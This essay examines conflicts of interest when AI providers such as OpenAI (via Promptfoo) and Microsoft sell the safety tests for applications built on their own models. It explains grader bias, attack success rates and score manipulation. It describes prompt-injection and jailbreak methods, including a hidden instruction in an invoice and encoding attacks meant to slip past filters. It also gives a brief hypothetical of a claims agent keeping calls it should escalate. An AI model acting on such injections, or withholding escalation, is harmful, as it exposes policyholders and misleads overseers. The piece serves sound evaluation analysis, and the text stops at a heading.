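# Conflicts of interest when AI model providers also sell safety evaluation

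## Who makes, hosts and runs an AI application, and who sells the tests

A company that wants to offer customers an AI system rarely trains the underlying model. It usually pays a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to use one, adds its own instructions and data, and then has to test whether the result is safe to release. Some model developers also sell the testing tools. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a small firm whose software attacks AI applications and records how often they fail. A business that builds on an OpenAI model can therefore test its application with a program that OpenAI owns, and by default another OpenAI model grades the answers. Accountants and credit-rating agencies faced the question of how much a verdict is worth when the company behind it has a stake in the result long before AI.

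### Three roles in one claims assistant

An insurer might want an AI assistant for claims. A policyholder with a flooded kitchen describes the damage in a chat window and uploads the plumber's invoice. The assistant looks up the policy, explains what it covers, opens a claim and books an adjuster. This insurer is hypothetical, but The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* lists State Farm among the early customers of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through other software as well as answering questions).

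The assistant runs on a general-purpose language model. The company that trained the model and offers it to others is the model provider. Training determines much of how the assistant behaves, including which requests it tends to refuse, though the provider has probably never read the insurer's policy wordings. The provider also decides when to retire the model in favour of a newer one.

The platform is the service that hosts the model, connects it to tools and the insurer's systems, and manages it. It may belong to the model provider or to someone else. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, host models from several makers. OpenAI's platform, Frontier, connects agents to data warehouses, customer records and internal applications, gives each agent an identity with its own access permissions, and logs what it does. Frontier also accepts agents from other companies.

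The insurer is the deployer, the company that puts the application to use. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation ("you handle home-insurance claims; never promise a payout"). It supplies the documents the assistant consults and chooses the tools it may call, such as one that reads a claim file and perhaps one that approves small payments. It also decides on guardrails, which are filters and rules that block or change the model's inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail might stop any message containing another customer's bank details.

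One company can fill several of these roles and do part of the work of another. OpenAI trains models and runs a platform. Through its Enterprise Frontier Program, it also sends engineers from The OpenAI Deployment Company to help customers design their systems, set up governance and run agents in production. The insurer would still be the deployer under that arrangement, but OpenAI would have helped make some of the choices about prompts, permissions and guardrails.

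### What a safety test consists of

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model or application behaves harmfully or breaks its rules. Testing the model alone does not show whether the application is safe. A model that did well in its maker's tests can still reveal one person's claim to another if somebody gave the application's lookup tool too much access.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* distinguishes this from ordinary evaluations, or "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as intended. For the insurer, an eval might check that the assistant quotes the right deductible. A red-team test might hide an instruction in the plumber's invoice for the assistant to approve the claim at once, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user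 writes prompts to get the model to break its own rules.

A grader then decides whether each tested response passes or fails. The grader can be a person, a program or a model. A large test produces more transcripts than staff will read, so the grader is often another language model.

Going by Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a run on the claims assistant would go roughly as follows. The insurer names its target and writes a "purpose" that states what the assistant is for, who uses it, and what it may and may not reveal. It then picks from dozens of plugins, each of which generates one type of attack. One tries to reach data that the user has no right to see, another uses a social pretext to get personal details, and another tries to get the assistant to commit the company to a contract. A model writes the attacks, five per plugin unless the insurer sets a different number. Promptfoo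 can also rework them by encoding the text so that filters miss it, or by spreading the attack over several turns. The assistant answers, and the grader marks each answer against the purpose the insurer wrote.

People usually quote the attack success rate from such a run, which is the share of hostile inputs that the grader judges to have produced a forbidden response. If the grader fails 10 of the answers to 200 attacks, the rate is 5 per cent. If it also passed 10 answers that did leak data, those are false passes and the real rate is 10 per cent, but nobody will notice unless someone rereads the transcripts. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* uses the term "false positive" for mistakes in either direction. The tool shows the grader's reasons and lets the user overturn a verdict by hand.

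These numbers also reach people outside the development team. Promptfoo can arrange its findings under outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk measures of the US standards institute NIST. So the insurer's board, or a supervisor, may come to rely on a rate without having read the transcripts behind it.

### How Promptfoo came to belong to OpenAI

Promptfoo started outside the model companies. Ian Webster led language-model engineering at Discord, the chat service, and concluded that existing security scanners did not address prompt injection or chatbots that make unauthorized promises to users. He wrote a tool on nights and weekends and released it as open source. According to The Next Web, he launched it commercially in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo, and the company raised about $23.4 million from investors before the sale.

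On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its acquisition of Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into the Frontier platform after the deal closed, making automated red teaming "a native part" of it. OpenAI also promised reporting features to help customers document their tests and meet compliance expectations. The companies did not disclose the price.

In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo cited access to research on the model itself and the systems that run it as a technical reason for selling. This is a serious argument, because people who can see how a model works inside may well write better attacks on it than people who can only send it messages.

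According to both announcements, the deal was subject to customary closing conditions. On 16 March 2026, Promptfoo posted a notice on the front page of its code saying that it "has joined OpenAI", and it now describes itself as part of OpenAI in its official repository. The deal has therefore closed, most likely within about a week of the announcement, though neither company seems to have issued a formal closing notice.

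OpenAI advertised that over 25 per cent of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, use Promptfoo, which would be more than 125 companies. This is Promptfoo's own count. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that *teams at* those companies rely on Promptfoo, and a single group of developers using the free version would be enough for that. At its funding round in July 2025, Promptfoo had counted a little over 30 Fortune 500 companies that ran its enterprise platform in production. That number is older and will have changed, but it measures something closer to institutional reliance. Promptfoo is also widely used by individual developers. The founders reported more than 350,000 users in total and 130,000 active each month, for a company of 23 people.

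### What the open-source promise covers

OpenAI and the founders promised existing users that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. As of the latest version of its repository, Promptfoo still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, copy, change or resell the code. The repository still offers side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and its description lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

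These promises offer some protection. If OpenAI neglected support for its rivals' models, outsiders could take the last good version and maintain it themselves. Anyone who suspected that OpenAI's models faced easier attacks could check the published attack code.

The licence covers the code that sends an answer for grading and records the result, but not the model that grades it. That model is a separate product, by default one of OpenAI's. *About the Grader* gives GPT-5 as the default, while Promptfoo's more recent guide to using OpenAI models, *OpenAI*, gives GPT-6 Sol. Users also can't see part of the attack generation, because Promptfoo runs it on its own remote service by default. If an insurer has no OpenAI account, Promptfoo routes both generation and grading through its own servers.

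The insurer can change the grader with a few lines in a configuration file, choosing a model from another maker or running an open model on its own hardware. However, the documentation warns that some providers, "such as Anthropic", may disable the accounts of people who generate harmful test cases, and it recommends staying with the default OpenAI provider. The warning is about writing attacks, but the same setting also controls grading. An insurer that follows the advice therefore gets an OpenAI grader as well as an OpenAI attacker, unless it sets the grader separately.

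OpenAI probably did not add this advice after buying Promptfoo. The page that carries it also recommends "a state-of-the-art model such as GPT 4.1", which dates from April 2025, so the text is probably older than the sale. The advice was a convenience when Promptfoo was independent, but it now links the test to the owner's own models, even if the wording never changed. The link looks easy to break, because Promptfoo tells users that grading "works well locally", whereas local models write noticeably worse attacks. Probably nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users break it.

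### The end of OpenAI's own Evals

Until this year OpenAI also had its own evaluation product, Evals, which ran inside its developer platform. On 3 June 2026 it told users it would retire Evals. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and programming interface would shut down on 30 November. In a migration guide dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

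The guide has users rebuild each test by hand. It warns that scores based on text similarity may differ between the two systems, and that users should validate any rebuilt grader, especially one that relies on a language model, before trusting it to detect a decline. The insurer therefore can't directly compare scores from before and after the move. If the assistant passed 97 per cent of its tests under Evals in September and 94 per cent under Promptfoo in December, the assistant may have got worse, or the new grader may be stricter. The clearest way to tell would have been to grade the same answers in both systems while both still ran. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, also warned that a release process that still depends on Evals may report a pass for a test that never ran.

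The change makes customers less dependent on OpenAI in one respect. Evals kept tests and results in OpenAI's dashboard, whereas a Promptfoo test is a file that the insurer can store with its own code, run on its own machines and use to test a competitor's model. But OpenAI has also replaced a tool that everyone knew was its own with one that many developers adopted because OpenAI didn't own it.

### What is on sale in December 2026

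OpenAI now has three testing offers for companies that build applications, and they differ a good deal in how much a customer can inspect or change.

| Offer | Who operates it | Which model grades by default | Can it test rivals' models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, open-source version | The customer | An OpenAI model, which the customer can replace | Yes, almost any model or application |
| OpenAI Red Teaming | OpenAI, as a managed service for enterprise customers | OpenAI's introductory page names none | Not stated |
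| Evaluation built into Frontier | OpenAI, as part of the platform | OpenAI's product page names none | The platform accepts other companies' agents; OpenAI does not specify which models they may use |

OpenAI tells customers of the managed service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have authority to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or third-party code. Such rules help keep an attack tool from people who would misuse it. But most applications contain other companies' components, and it is unclear how the rule would apply to a claims assistant that calls a rival's model. OpenAI also advertises built-in evaluation in Frontier without mentioning Promptfoo, so it is unclear how far the integration announced in March has gone.

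Google, Amazon and Microsoft are in the same position as OpenAI. They train models, host them in their own clouds and offer evaluation tools there. Anthropic and OpenAI also have products in a neighbouring business, scanning ordinary software for security flaws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026 and that OpenAI widened access to Codex Security on the day it announced the Promptfoo deal.

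Some evaluators have no model to sell, but they mostly assess something other than a customer's application. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols for that work include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so OpenAI does manage assessors' independence when its own models are being tested. These assessments don't show whether the insurer's claims assistant will open a stranger's file. To find out, the insurer has to run its own tests or hire somebody to run them, and OpenAI owns the tool it recommends for doing so.

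## What a conflict of interest is, and which ones arise here

A conflict of interest is a position someone is in, and a person can be in it without having done anything wrong. For example, an insurer that tests its claims assistant with Promptfoo may well be using OpenAI's tool to judge an application that runs on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could have a conflict of interest there even if it has never biased a result.

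### What the definition requires

The usual definition comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished the primary interest that a professional's judgment is supposed to serve from secondary interests, such as money, that may sway it. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), by a committee of the US National Academies, built on Thompson's work and defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. Most secondary interests are legitimate. A researcher's desire for a promotion, for example, is a problem only if it counts for more than the evidence. In a safety test, the primary interest is an accurate account of how the application behaves under attack, and a secondary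 interest is anything the tester gains from one result rather than another.

Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the term had a clear meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson tried to explain it. Courts had dealt with the problem by 1803, when the English judge Lord Eldon held that trustees could not buy the property they managed for others, even if the sale was honest and they made no profit. Trustees know the property in detail, so they can exploit that knowledge while the sale still looks fair. A model provider that tests its own model is in a similar position, because it knows more about the model than any customer does. That knowledge makes it a good tester but also makes a slanted test hard to detect.

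According to the philosopher Michael Davis, someone has a conflict of interest when another party depends on their judgment and they have an interest that tends to interfere with it. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, he discusses an engineer whom a university asks to sit on a committee that hands out research money, while her own proposal competes for the same money. Davis writes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve." She might mark down rival proposals without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she goes too easy on them.

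This account excludes much of what people loosely call a conflict of interest. A seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one have conflicting interests, but the buyer isn't relying on the seller to judge anything on the buyer's behalf. The account also excludes purely mechanical decisions, such as a program's check for a bank account number in the assistant's reply, because they involve no judgment that could be distorted. A grader does need judgment to decide whether "we should be able to cover that" amounts to promising a payout, and so did whoever wrote its instructions.

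A grader model owns no shares in OpenAI, of course. The interest belongs to the company, and it can reach the verdict through the people who choose the default grader, write the grading instructions and decide which attacks to include. (A grader might also favour a related model's answers without anyone wanting it to, which is self-preference and needs separate evidence.)

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue for a narrow use of "conflict of interest", because a label that covers every belief and career hope makes the problem look impossible to manage. They apply it to cases where others rely on a person's judgment, where someone could in principle remove the interest, and where the interest pushes consistently in one direction. Industry funding of research meets these criteria, and it tilts results towards the sponsor's product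 even after researchers control for other biases in the methods.

The two accounts seem to disagree, because Davis's engineer might err either way. This disagreement matters less for a model provider, which has several interests. Each would bias the scores in a fairly predictable direction, but some would make them better and others worse. One can therefore be confident that a conflict of interest exists without knowing whether the scores are too good or too bad.

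### Why correct scores don't remove it

Even if the insurer runs 200 attacks and the grader judges every answer correctly, OpenAI has a conflict of interest throughout because it has a stake in the result.

Suppose the grader passes ten answers that leaked personal data because they were in Portuguese and it handles Portuguese poorly. That is an honest error, which a grader from a company with nothing else to sell could also make. If the grader missed such leaks more often when an OpenAI model had written the answers, that would be bias, even if nobody at OpenAI had intended or noticed it. Fraud would require someone to know about the leaks and arrange for the grader to pass them. The National Academies treat a judgment that an interest has actually distorted as a different kind of offence from the conflict itself, one that calls for different procedures.

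The conflict matters mostly because the people who rely on the scores can't check them. The insurer's board won't reread 200 transcripts, and a policyholder will never see them. Experts who could check the scores may get the chance only after the damage is done. Many verdicts are also close calls on which reasonable reviewers could disagree, so the insurer has to trust that the grader's owner had no reason to prefer one verdict over the other. Even if a result is accurate, a supervisor may discount it because the company that produced it also sold the model.

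Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess the likelihood of undue influence by how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. They assess the possible harm by what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether the decision-maker answers to anyone independent. They accept some conflicts where the benefit is large enough. A scientist who holds the patent on a discovery may help design an early trial because the trial may be less safe without her. Promptfoo's founders make a similar argument when they say that access to OpenAI's research will improve their tests. That benefit could justify tolerating the conflict, with safeguards, but would not remove it.

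### What each party stands to gain

OpenAI's largest interest is in selling models. A customer whose assistant fails a safety test may delay the launch, switch to another model or tell other companies about the failure, so OpenAI has a reason to be lenient when the application runs on one of its own models. In March 2026 Brookings put OpenAI's annual revenue at around $20 billion, more than 800 times the total Promptfoo raised as an independent company. Promptfoo's income depended on people trusting its tests when it was independent, but OpenAI's income from testing is probably minor compared with its income from models.

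A provider's interest in its reputation affects its incentives less simply than its interest in sales. A provider that approves an application that leaks data may have a better quarter, but later face a public scandal that names its model. Over several years, a provider should want accurate tests, at least for failures that people would trace back to the model. It has less reason to care about failures that customers would blame on the insurer's prompt or permissions.

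A tester that also sells repairs, such as guardrails or engineers' time to redesign an application, has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the test finds plenty to fix. When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, it described a business that helps companies both find vulnerabilities and fix them. Once the customer has paid for repairs, the incentive reverses, since the seller wants the repeat test to show that they worked. Such a tester might be too strict in the first test and too lenient in the second, which would make the improvement look larger to the insurer than it was.

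Rivalry gives providers a reason to judge other companies' models harshly, and it now extends to applications. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), general-purpose models are becoming hard to tell apart, so the companies that make them are moving into applications to recover what they spend on data centres. There they compete with software firms that build on their models. Brookings, which counts Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its donors, calls this an inherent conflict of interest because the provider controls something its competitors need.

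On Davis's stricter account, a provider that competes with another firm has a conflict of interest only when it also judges that firm's product. This can now happen, because a software firm that builds claims assistants on an OpenAI model competes with OpenAI's own claims product and may test its assistants with OpenAI's tool.

Competition between providers has led Anthropic to cut off two rivals' access to its models. Brookings recounts that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through a coding application. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, and OpenAI and Google have similar bans. Comparative test results,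 including safety results, evidently have commercial value to these companies.

A provider that owns a testing tool has an interest in the data that passes through it. Transcripts from a rival's customer show what the customer is building and where the rival's model fails. This interest gives the provider a reason to want many users, including users of other companies' models, and to prefer that tests run on its own servers, but it doesn't bias scores in either direction.

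The insurer also has an interest in passing, because its product team has a launch date and a clean report satisfies the board. Some buyers will care more about the compliance reports OpenAI promised than about the test itself. Others will want a strict tool, because a data leak would harm them far more than a late launch. Within one insurer, the security team may want a strict test while the product team prefers a lenient one. If the insurer tests only for its own information, a flattering score mainly misleads the insurer itself. Once it shows the score to a supervisor or business partner, that party is relying on its judgment, and its wish to pass becomes a conflict of interest.

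### OpenAI builds the agent and supplies its graders

On 22 July OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI Presence, a product for running AI agents in customer service and internal work. OpenAI lists insurance claims as one use, in which the agent collects information from the customer, applies the claims policy, updates the company's systems and sends complex or risky cases to specialists. Engineers from OpenAI or a few large consulting partners lead each deployment, and customers can't set the product up on their own.

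In the usual process OpenAI describes, the engineers and the customer define the goals and success criteria, connect the necessary systems, and turn the customer's policies and permissions into rules for the agent. The agent then goes through a security, privacy and legal review, simulations, evaluations and acceptance testing, and finally a staged launch. Kobsik (2026) reported in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* that OpenAI's engineers manage testing through to launch when a project goes beyond the standard product. OpenAI supplies the models the agent runs on, as well as the simulated conversations, graders and guardrails. After launch, its coding agent, Codex, examines problems and proposes changes.

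So the judges are OpenAI's graders, together with the engineers and customer staff who read the results. They have wide discretion. OpenAI has the graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated to a person "when appropriate". If a policyholder mentions that the ceiling is sagging, and the agent books an adjuster for Thursday instead of passing the call to a person, the judges have to decide whether that counts as a failure.

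OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer fewer escalations. It advertises that Presence resolves 75 per cent of inbound issues on its own English-language support line without human help, and that handoffs to people fell by 15 percentage points in ten days. Those may be real improvements in service, but the handoff rate also falls when an agent keeps calls it should have passed on, and only the grading would distinguish the two.

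This is self-review, since OpenAI judges work that it has done or supplied. The conflict is serious by the National Academies' criteria because OpenAI's stake is large, the relationship can last for years, and the graders decide many borderline cases. Several features of Presence reduce the risk. The customer sets the policies, can test each proposed change against the version in use, and must approve it before it goes live. The customer also knows who built the agent. Davis would accept some conflicts on roughly those terms, provided that the client understands how the adviser's judgment may suffer and the arrangement doesn't discredit the profession. Those terms cover the insurer's consent, but not that of the policyholder with the sagging ceiling, who also relies on the test and hasn't been asked.

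### OpenAI's tool tests an application built on Claude

Now suppose the claims assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude and the insurer tests it with Promptfoo's default settings, which use an OpenAI model to judge the answers. The insurer describes the assistant's purpose and picks the attacks, while Promptfoo's staff, who work for OpenAI, decide how the attacks work and what the grading instructions contain. The insurer's developers rely on the result, and so may managers deciding whether to stay with Claude.

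Rivalry would push this test towards harshness. But too much harshness is easier to catch than too much leniency, because developers investigate failures and not passes. If the tool reports that Claude leaked a claim file and the transcript shows no leak, somebody will soon notice. An unfair comparison could therefore last longer if the grader were slightly too lenient with the OpenAI version than if it were obviously too harsh on the Claude version. OpenAI also has a reason to keep the tool fair, since Webster and D'Angelo promised to continue supporting many providers, and users of other models would leave if they stopped trusting it.

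A separate issue is which data leaves the insurer's network. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that this depends on how the insurer sets up the tool. The assistant always runs on the insurer's side, and its calls to Claude go directly to Anthropic, but the setup determines where the attacks are written and the answers are graded.

| Setup | Where attack writing and grading happen | What reaches Promptfoo's servers |
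|---|---|---|
| Default, with no OpenAI key or usable ChatGPT login | Promptfoo's servers | The assistant's stated purpose, the attack settings and the user's email; for grading, the prompts, the assistant's answers and the grading criteria |
| The user's own OpenAI key | The user's OpenAI account, except for attacks that only Promptfoo's servers can generate | Usually only usage data, plus what those attacks require |
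| Another provider's model, such as Claude | That provider, with the same exception | The same |
| Enterprise On-Prem, the isolated paid version | Inside the customer's network | Nothing |

The exception matters for this insurer because Promptfoo lists the insurance attacks among those that need its servers, along with indirect prompt injection, as in the plumber's invoice. An insurer that wants those tests has to use the hosted service or buy the isolated version. Promptfoo also offers a setting that turns off remote generation where it can, but warns that this doesn't guarantee network isolation. By default, Promptfoo doesn't collect passwords and keys stored locally, but it does receive credentials typed into its setup forms, and it tells users not to enter real ones there.

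A developer who uses their own OpenAI key keeps most transcripts off Promptfoo's servers, but the transcripts still go to OpenAI, which now owns both services. If the application is built on Claude, the key changes which part of OpenAI handles the data and on what terms. The grading stays away from OpenAI only if the developer uses another provider's model, a local model or the isolated version.

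Promptfoo's other pages don't quite match this account. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that the team has no access to requests or responses, that all data stays on the user's machine unless the user shares it, and that the company collects no personally identifiable information. That description fits an ordinary local evaluation better than hosted red teaming. The answers also list GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM among the supported models, so they are probably old. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in March, describes the red-team features as opt-in and says that they send prompts to its servers. The notice lets Promptfoo share personal information with other companies in its corporate group, but it doesn't cover personal information that Promptfoo processes for business customers, so the insurer's contract would have to settle whether Promptfoo can share that information.

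OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and not to keep prompts or responses for eligible customers with zero data retention. Promptfoo's data-handling documentation doesn't explain whether those terms cover its hosted service. Nothing in these documents suggests that OpenAI studies the failures of Claude applications to improve its own products or win customers. The conflict of interest is that OpenAI has both access to those failures and a reason to study them.

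### A platform tests its own models beside other companies'

A cloud company that hosts several makers' models has a milder interest in each result because it earns something whichever model the insurer picks. But it probably earns more from a model it trained itself or sells directly, so it has a reason to steer the comparison toward that model, which it can do even if every verdict is correct.

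Suppose the platform's own model fails 2 per cent of jailbreaks and 12 per cent of prompt injections, while an outside model fails 12 per cent of jailbreaks and 2 per cent of injections. If four-fifths of the attacks are jailbreaks, the platform's model has a failure rate of 4 per cent and the outside model 10 per cent. If four-fifths are injections, the figures swap. Every answer is marked correctly in both cases, but the platform decides the mix of attacks, the thresholds and the order in which a results page lists the models. Customers rely on those decisions when they choose between models, and the outside makers have to accept them.

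OpenAI's Frontier has a similar structure, although it is a platform for agents rather than a general cloud. In its launch announcement, OpenAI showed a single evaluation layer beneath its own agents, the customer's agents and other vendors' agents. An insurer that runs one agent of each kind would evaluate all three with OpenAI's tools.

Sometimes a technical limit ties a platform to a particular company's grader. According to documentation Microsoft published in 2025, its scripting tool GenAIScript, which can run Promptfoo's attacks, required a grader from OpenAI or from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models. Microsoft presented this as a limit on which providers the feature supported, and that may be all it was. Whatever the reason, people running the tests had to use one of those graders.

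### The user replaces the grader

An insurer that uses Promptfoo's open-source tool can also replace the default grader. If it runs an open model on its own hardware instead, OpenAI no longer provides the model that decides whether an answer passes.

OpenAI keeps some discretion even then. Its staff maintain the attack types and the standard grading instructions, and Promptfoo lets users supply their own models only for attacks that don't require its servers. But a model that OpenAI doesn't control now decides the borderline cases. By the National Academies' criteria, this is a much weaker conflict for OpenAI than the one in Presence.

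Using Claude to grade an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model would add only a weak conflict of interest, even though Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors. Anthropic has no part in setting up the test and probably doesn't know that it is happening, so it has little opportunity to act on its interest in this particular result.

The insurer has more discretion than before, because it now picks the grader as well as the attacks. A team under pressure could try three graders and keep the one with the fewest reported failures, perhaps telling itself that the other two were oversensitive, which might be true. Bero and Grundy's point about removable interests applies here, because the insurer could let people outside the product team choose the grader before anyone sees a score. Otherwise, a supervisor who receives the result may be relying on a grader that the team under test chose alone.

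## How a provider's tool arrives at a safety score

A safety score depends on more than the grader. Before grading starts, someone describes what the application is for, picks the risks to test and decides how hard the attacks should be. Afterwards, someone decides how bad an answer must be to count as a failure. An insurer that uses Promptfoo can change almost all of these settings. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications, the customer connects its application and Microsoft makes most of these decisions.

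Foundry's testing tools have two parts. The risk and safety evaluations label an application's answers, and the AI Red Teaming Agent attacks the application. Microsoft explains that the agent then uses those same evaluations to work out how many attacks succeeded. In a transparency note on the evaluations, Microsoft states that it has evaluated the models that Azure, its cloud service, sells directly, but not models from other makers such as Anthropic. It tells customers to run their own tests in both cases.

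### Describing the application and choosing the risks

Promptfoo uses the insurer's statement of purpose to write the attacks and then to grade the answers. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* compares two descriptions of a chatbot for employees. The good one states what an ordinary employee may see, such as the holiday policy, and may not see, such as information about colleagues. The bad one is a single sentence that calls it a company chatbot for employees, without the information the grader needs to treat a colleague's salary as off limits.

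Suppose the insurer forgets to mention in its written purpose that adjusters' notes are confidential. The grader may well pass an answer that tells a policyholder an adjuster thought her claim looked inflated, and few of the attacks will be designed to elicit such notes. If the insurer writes no purpose at all, Promptfoo infers one from the application's prompts, so a rule missing from the system prompt will probably be missing from the test too.

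Foundry's content evaluations need no such description, because Microsoft applies the same definitions of violent or hateful content to every application. That makes it harder for a customer to skew the results in its own favour, but it also means the test can't account for what a claims assistant should keep secret. Microsoft has begun to address this for agents. By June 2026 it offered a preview of an evaluator that checks an agent's actions against a user-verified policy on forbidden actions, and another that checks for leaks of financial, health and other personal data.

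The next decision is which risks to test. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 plugins, and the user can pick from them or accept a default set. A longer list can make the overall score look better. If the insurer sends 40 attacks that try to reach other customers' data and 8 succeed, the attack success rate is 20 per cent. If it adds 160 attempts to draw out hate speech and the assistant refuses them all, the rate falls to 4 per cent, although the assistant leaks as much as before. A board that sees only the total, without a breakdown by risk, would miss the problem.

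Promptfoo also generates its attacks in English unless the user chooses another language. It recommends adding languages with less training data, such as Bengali or Swahili, because they often reveal weaknesses that English tests miss. An insurer with many Portuguese-speaking customers would need to change the default setting to test attacks in Portuguese.

In Foundry, Microsoft fixes the list of risks and is fairly open about the gaps. It defines hateful and unfair content to include remarks about religion, sexual orientation and ability, but its test covers only some groups defined by gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity or nationality. Microsoft says the test doesn't cover disability, sexuality or religion, so an assistant that treated disabled policyholders' claims with suspicion could get a perfect score for fairness. Microsoft says its tests for sexual, violent and self-harm content are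 even less developed and rest on a "preliminary conceptualization" of those harms. The June documentation adds evaluators for insecure code and for unfounded guesses about a person's emotions or background, but doesn't report that Microsoft has closed the older gaps.

### Writing the attacks and collecting the answers

According to the transparency note, Foundry uses a specially trained version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to attack the customer's application. The red teaming agent can rework the attacks with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack software. When Microsoft (2025) extended the agent that November, it advertised more than 20 attack strategies.

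By default, Promptfoo sends each attack in its plain form and also reworks it in two ways. One chains together jailbreak techniques from research papers. The other uses an AI agent that learns from its earlier attempts against the same application. The second method should find more failures than a fixed list of old techniques, so switching it off would probably make any application look safer.

The number of attempts a tester allows can affect the measured success rate as much as the attacker's skill. If a single attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the rate rises to 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* estimates that the reported rate can move by 50 percentage points or more, depending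 on how researchers define an attempt and a success and on which prompts they select.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Microsoft researchers (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that the evidence often doesn't support conclusions about which system is safer, because people compare rates from unlike tests or from tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. A provider could compare its model's rate on an easy test with a competitor's rate on a hard one, and most readers wouldn't ask how many attempts each attack got.

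Customers can also make the test easier or harder, sometimes without meaning to. Promptfoo lets them cap the length of each message and discards reworked attacks that exceed the cap. The cap makes the test realistic if the claims assistant's chat window accepts only 280 characters, but if users can paste in a whole letter, it removes attacks that a real attacker could use. Another option adds cases that the assistant failed in earlier runs to the next run. This is a sensible way to check repairs, but the new rate isn't directly comparable with the old one because it comes from a different set of attacks.

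The insurer also decides whether to connect the bare model or the whole application to the tool. Some responses never get a verdict, because when Promptfoo can't parse output, it records an error instead of a pass or a fail. If 60 of 200 responses end that way, the test shows how the assistant handles only 140 attacks.

### How Microsoft checks its grader

Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that automated judges, not people, also assign the success rates in almost every research paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

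As of April 2026, Foundry's transparency note describes a second GPT-4o model that labels the answers. This model rates the severity of violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content from 0 to 7 and gives a reason for each score. For most other risks, it records only whether the problem is present.

To check this grader, Microsoft had people and the grader label the same 500 English texts for each type of content, along with 500 examples involving images. It then counted how often the two scores matched exactly, came within one level of each other or came within two. The scores matched often for sexual and self-harm content, and less often for violence and for hate and unfairness. Microsoft didn't publish the percentages.

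Microsoft discloses that the grader's instructions began as a copy of the human labellers' instructions but later diverged, most of all for hate and unfairness. When the scores disagree, the grader may have made a mistake or may have correctly followed a different rule. Microsoft attributes the lower agreement partly to this divergence and partly to longer, more complicated instructions.

Even a high rate of approximate matches wouldn't show that the grader gets passes and failures right. By default, Foundry passes an answer that scores 3 or less and fails one that scores 4 or more. If a person gives an answer 5 and the grader gives it 3, the scores count as an approximate match because they are within two levels, but the person's score is a fail and the grader's is a pass. Scores of 0 and 3 aren't an approximate match, though both are passes. An insurer would learn more from the rate of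 false passes, which are answers that people failed and the grader passed.

The choice of texts also affects the match rate. Microsoft notes that agreement would probably be higher if all the samples were harmless, since harmless texts are easier to label. A grader that scored everything 0 would agree with people on every harmless text but miss every harmful one. All the samples in the check were single exchanges, so the results may not hold for a long conversation in which a policyholder gradually persuades the assistant to give a harmful answer.

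Microsoft warns that the grader may score severe violence as "low" or "very low". It tells customers to have domain experts review the results and advises them not to rely on the tool's output alone. It also suggests sharing the results with auditors, who would need to know about these limits.

The newer documentation, from June 2026, no longer names GPT-4o and refers only to a set of language models that Microsoft hosts, so customers can't tell from it which model judges their application. It also contains no new comparison with human labels. Customers choose the grading model when they use Foundry to grade qualities such as fluency, but they have to use Microsoft's for the safety tests. This stops them from looking for a lenient grader inside the tool. They can still mark results as right or wrong in a feedback column, or have someone else grade the answers outside the tool.

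### How a customer can change Promptfoo's grader

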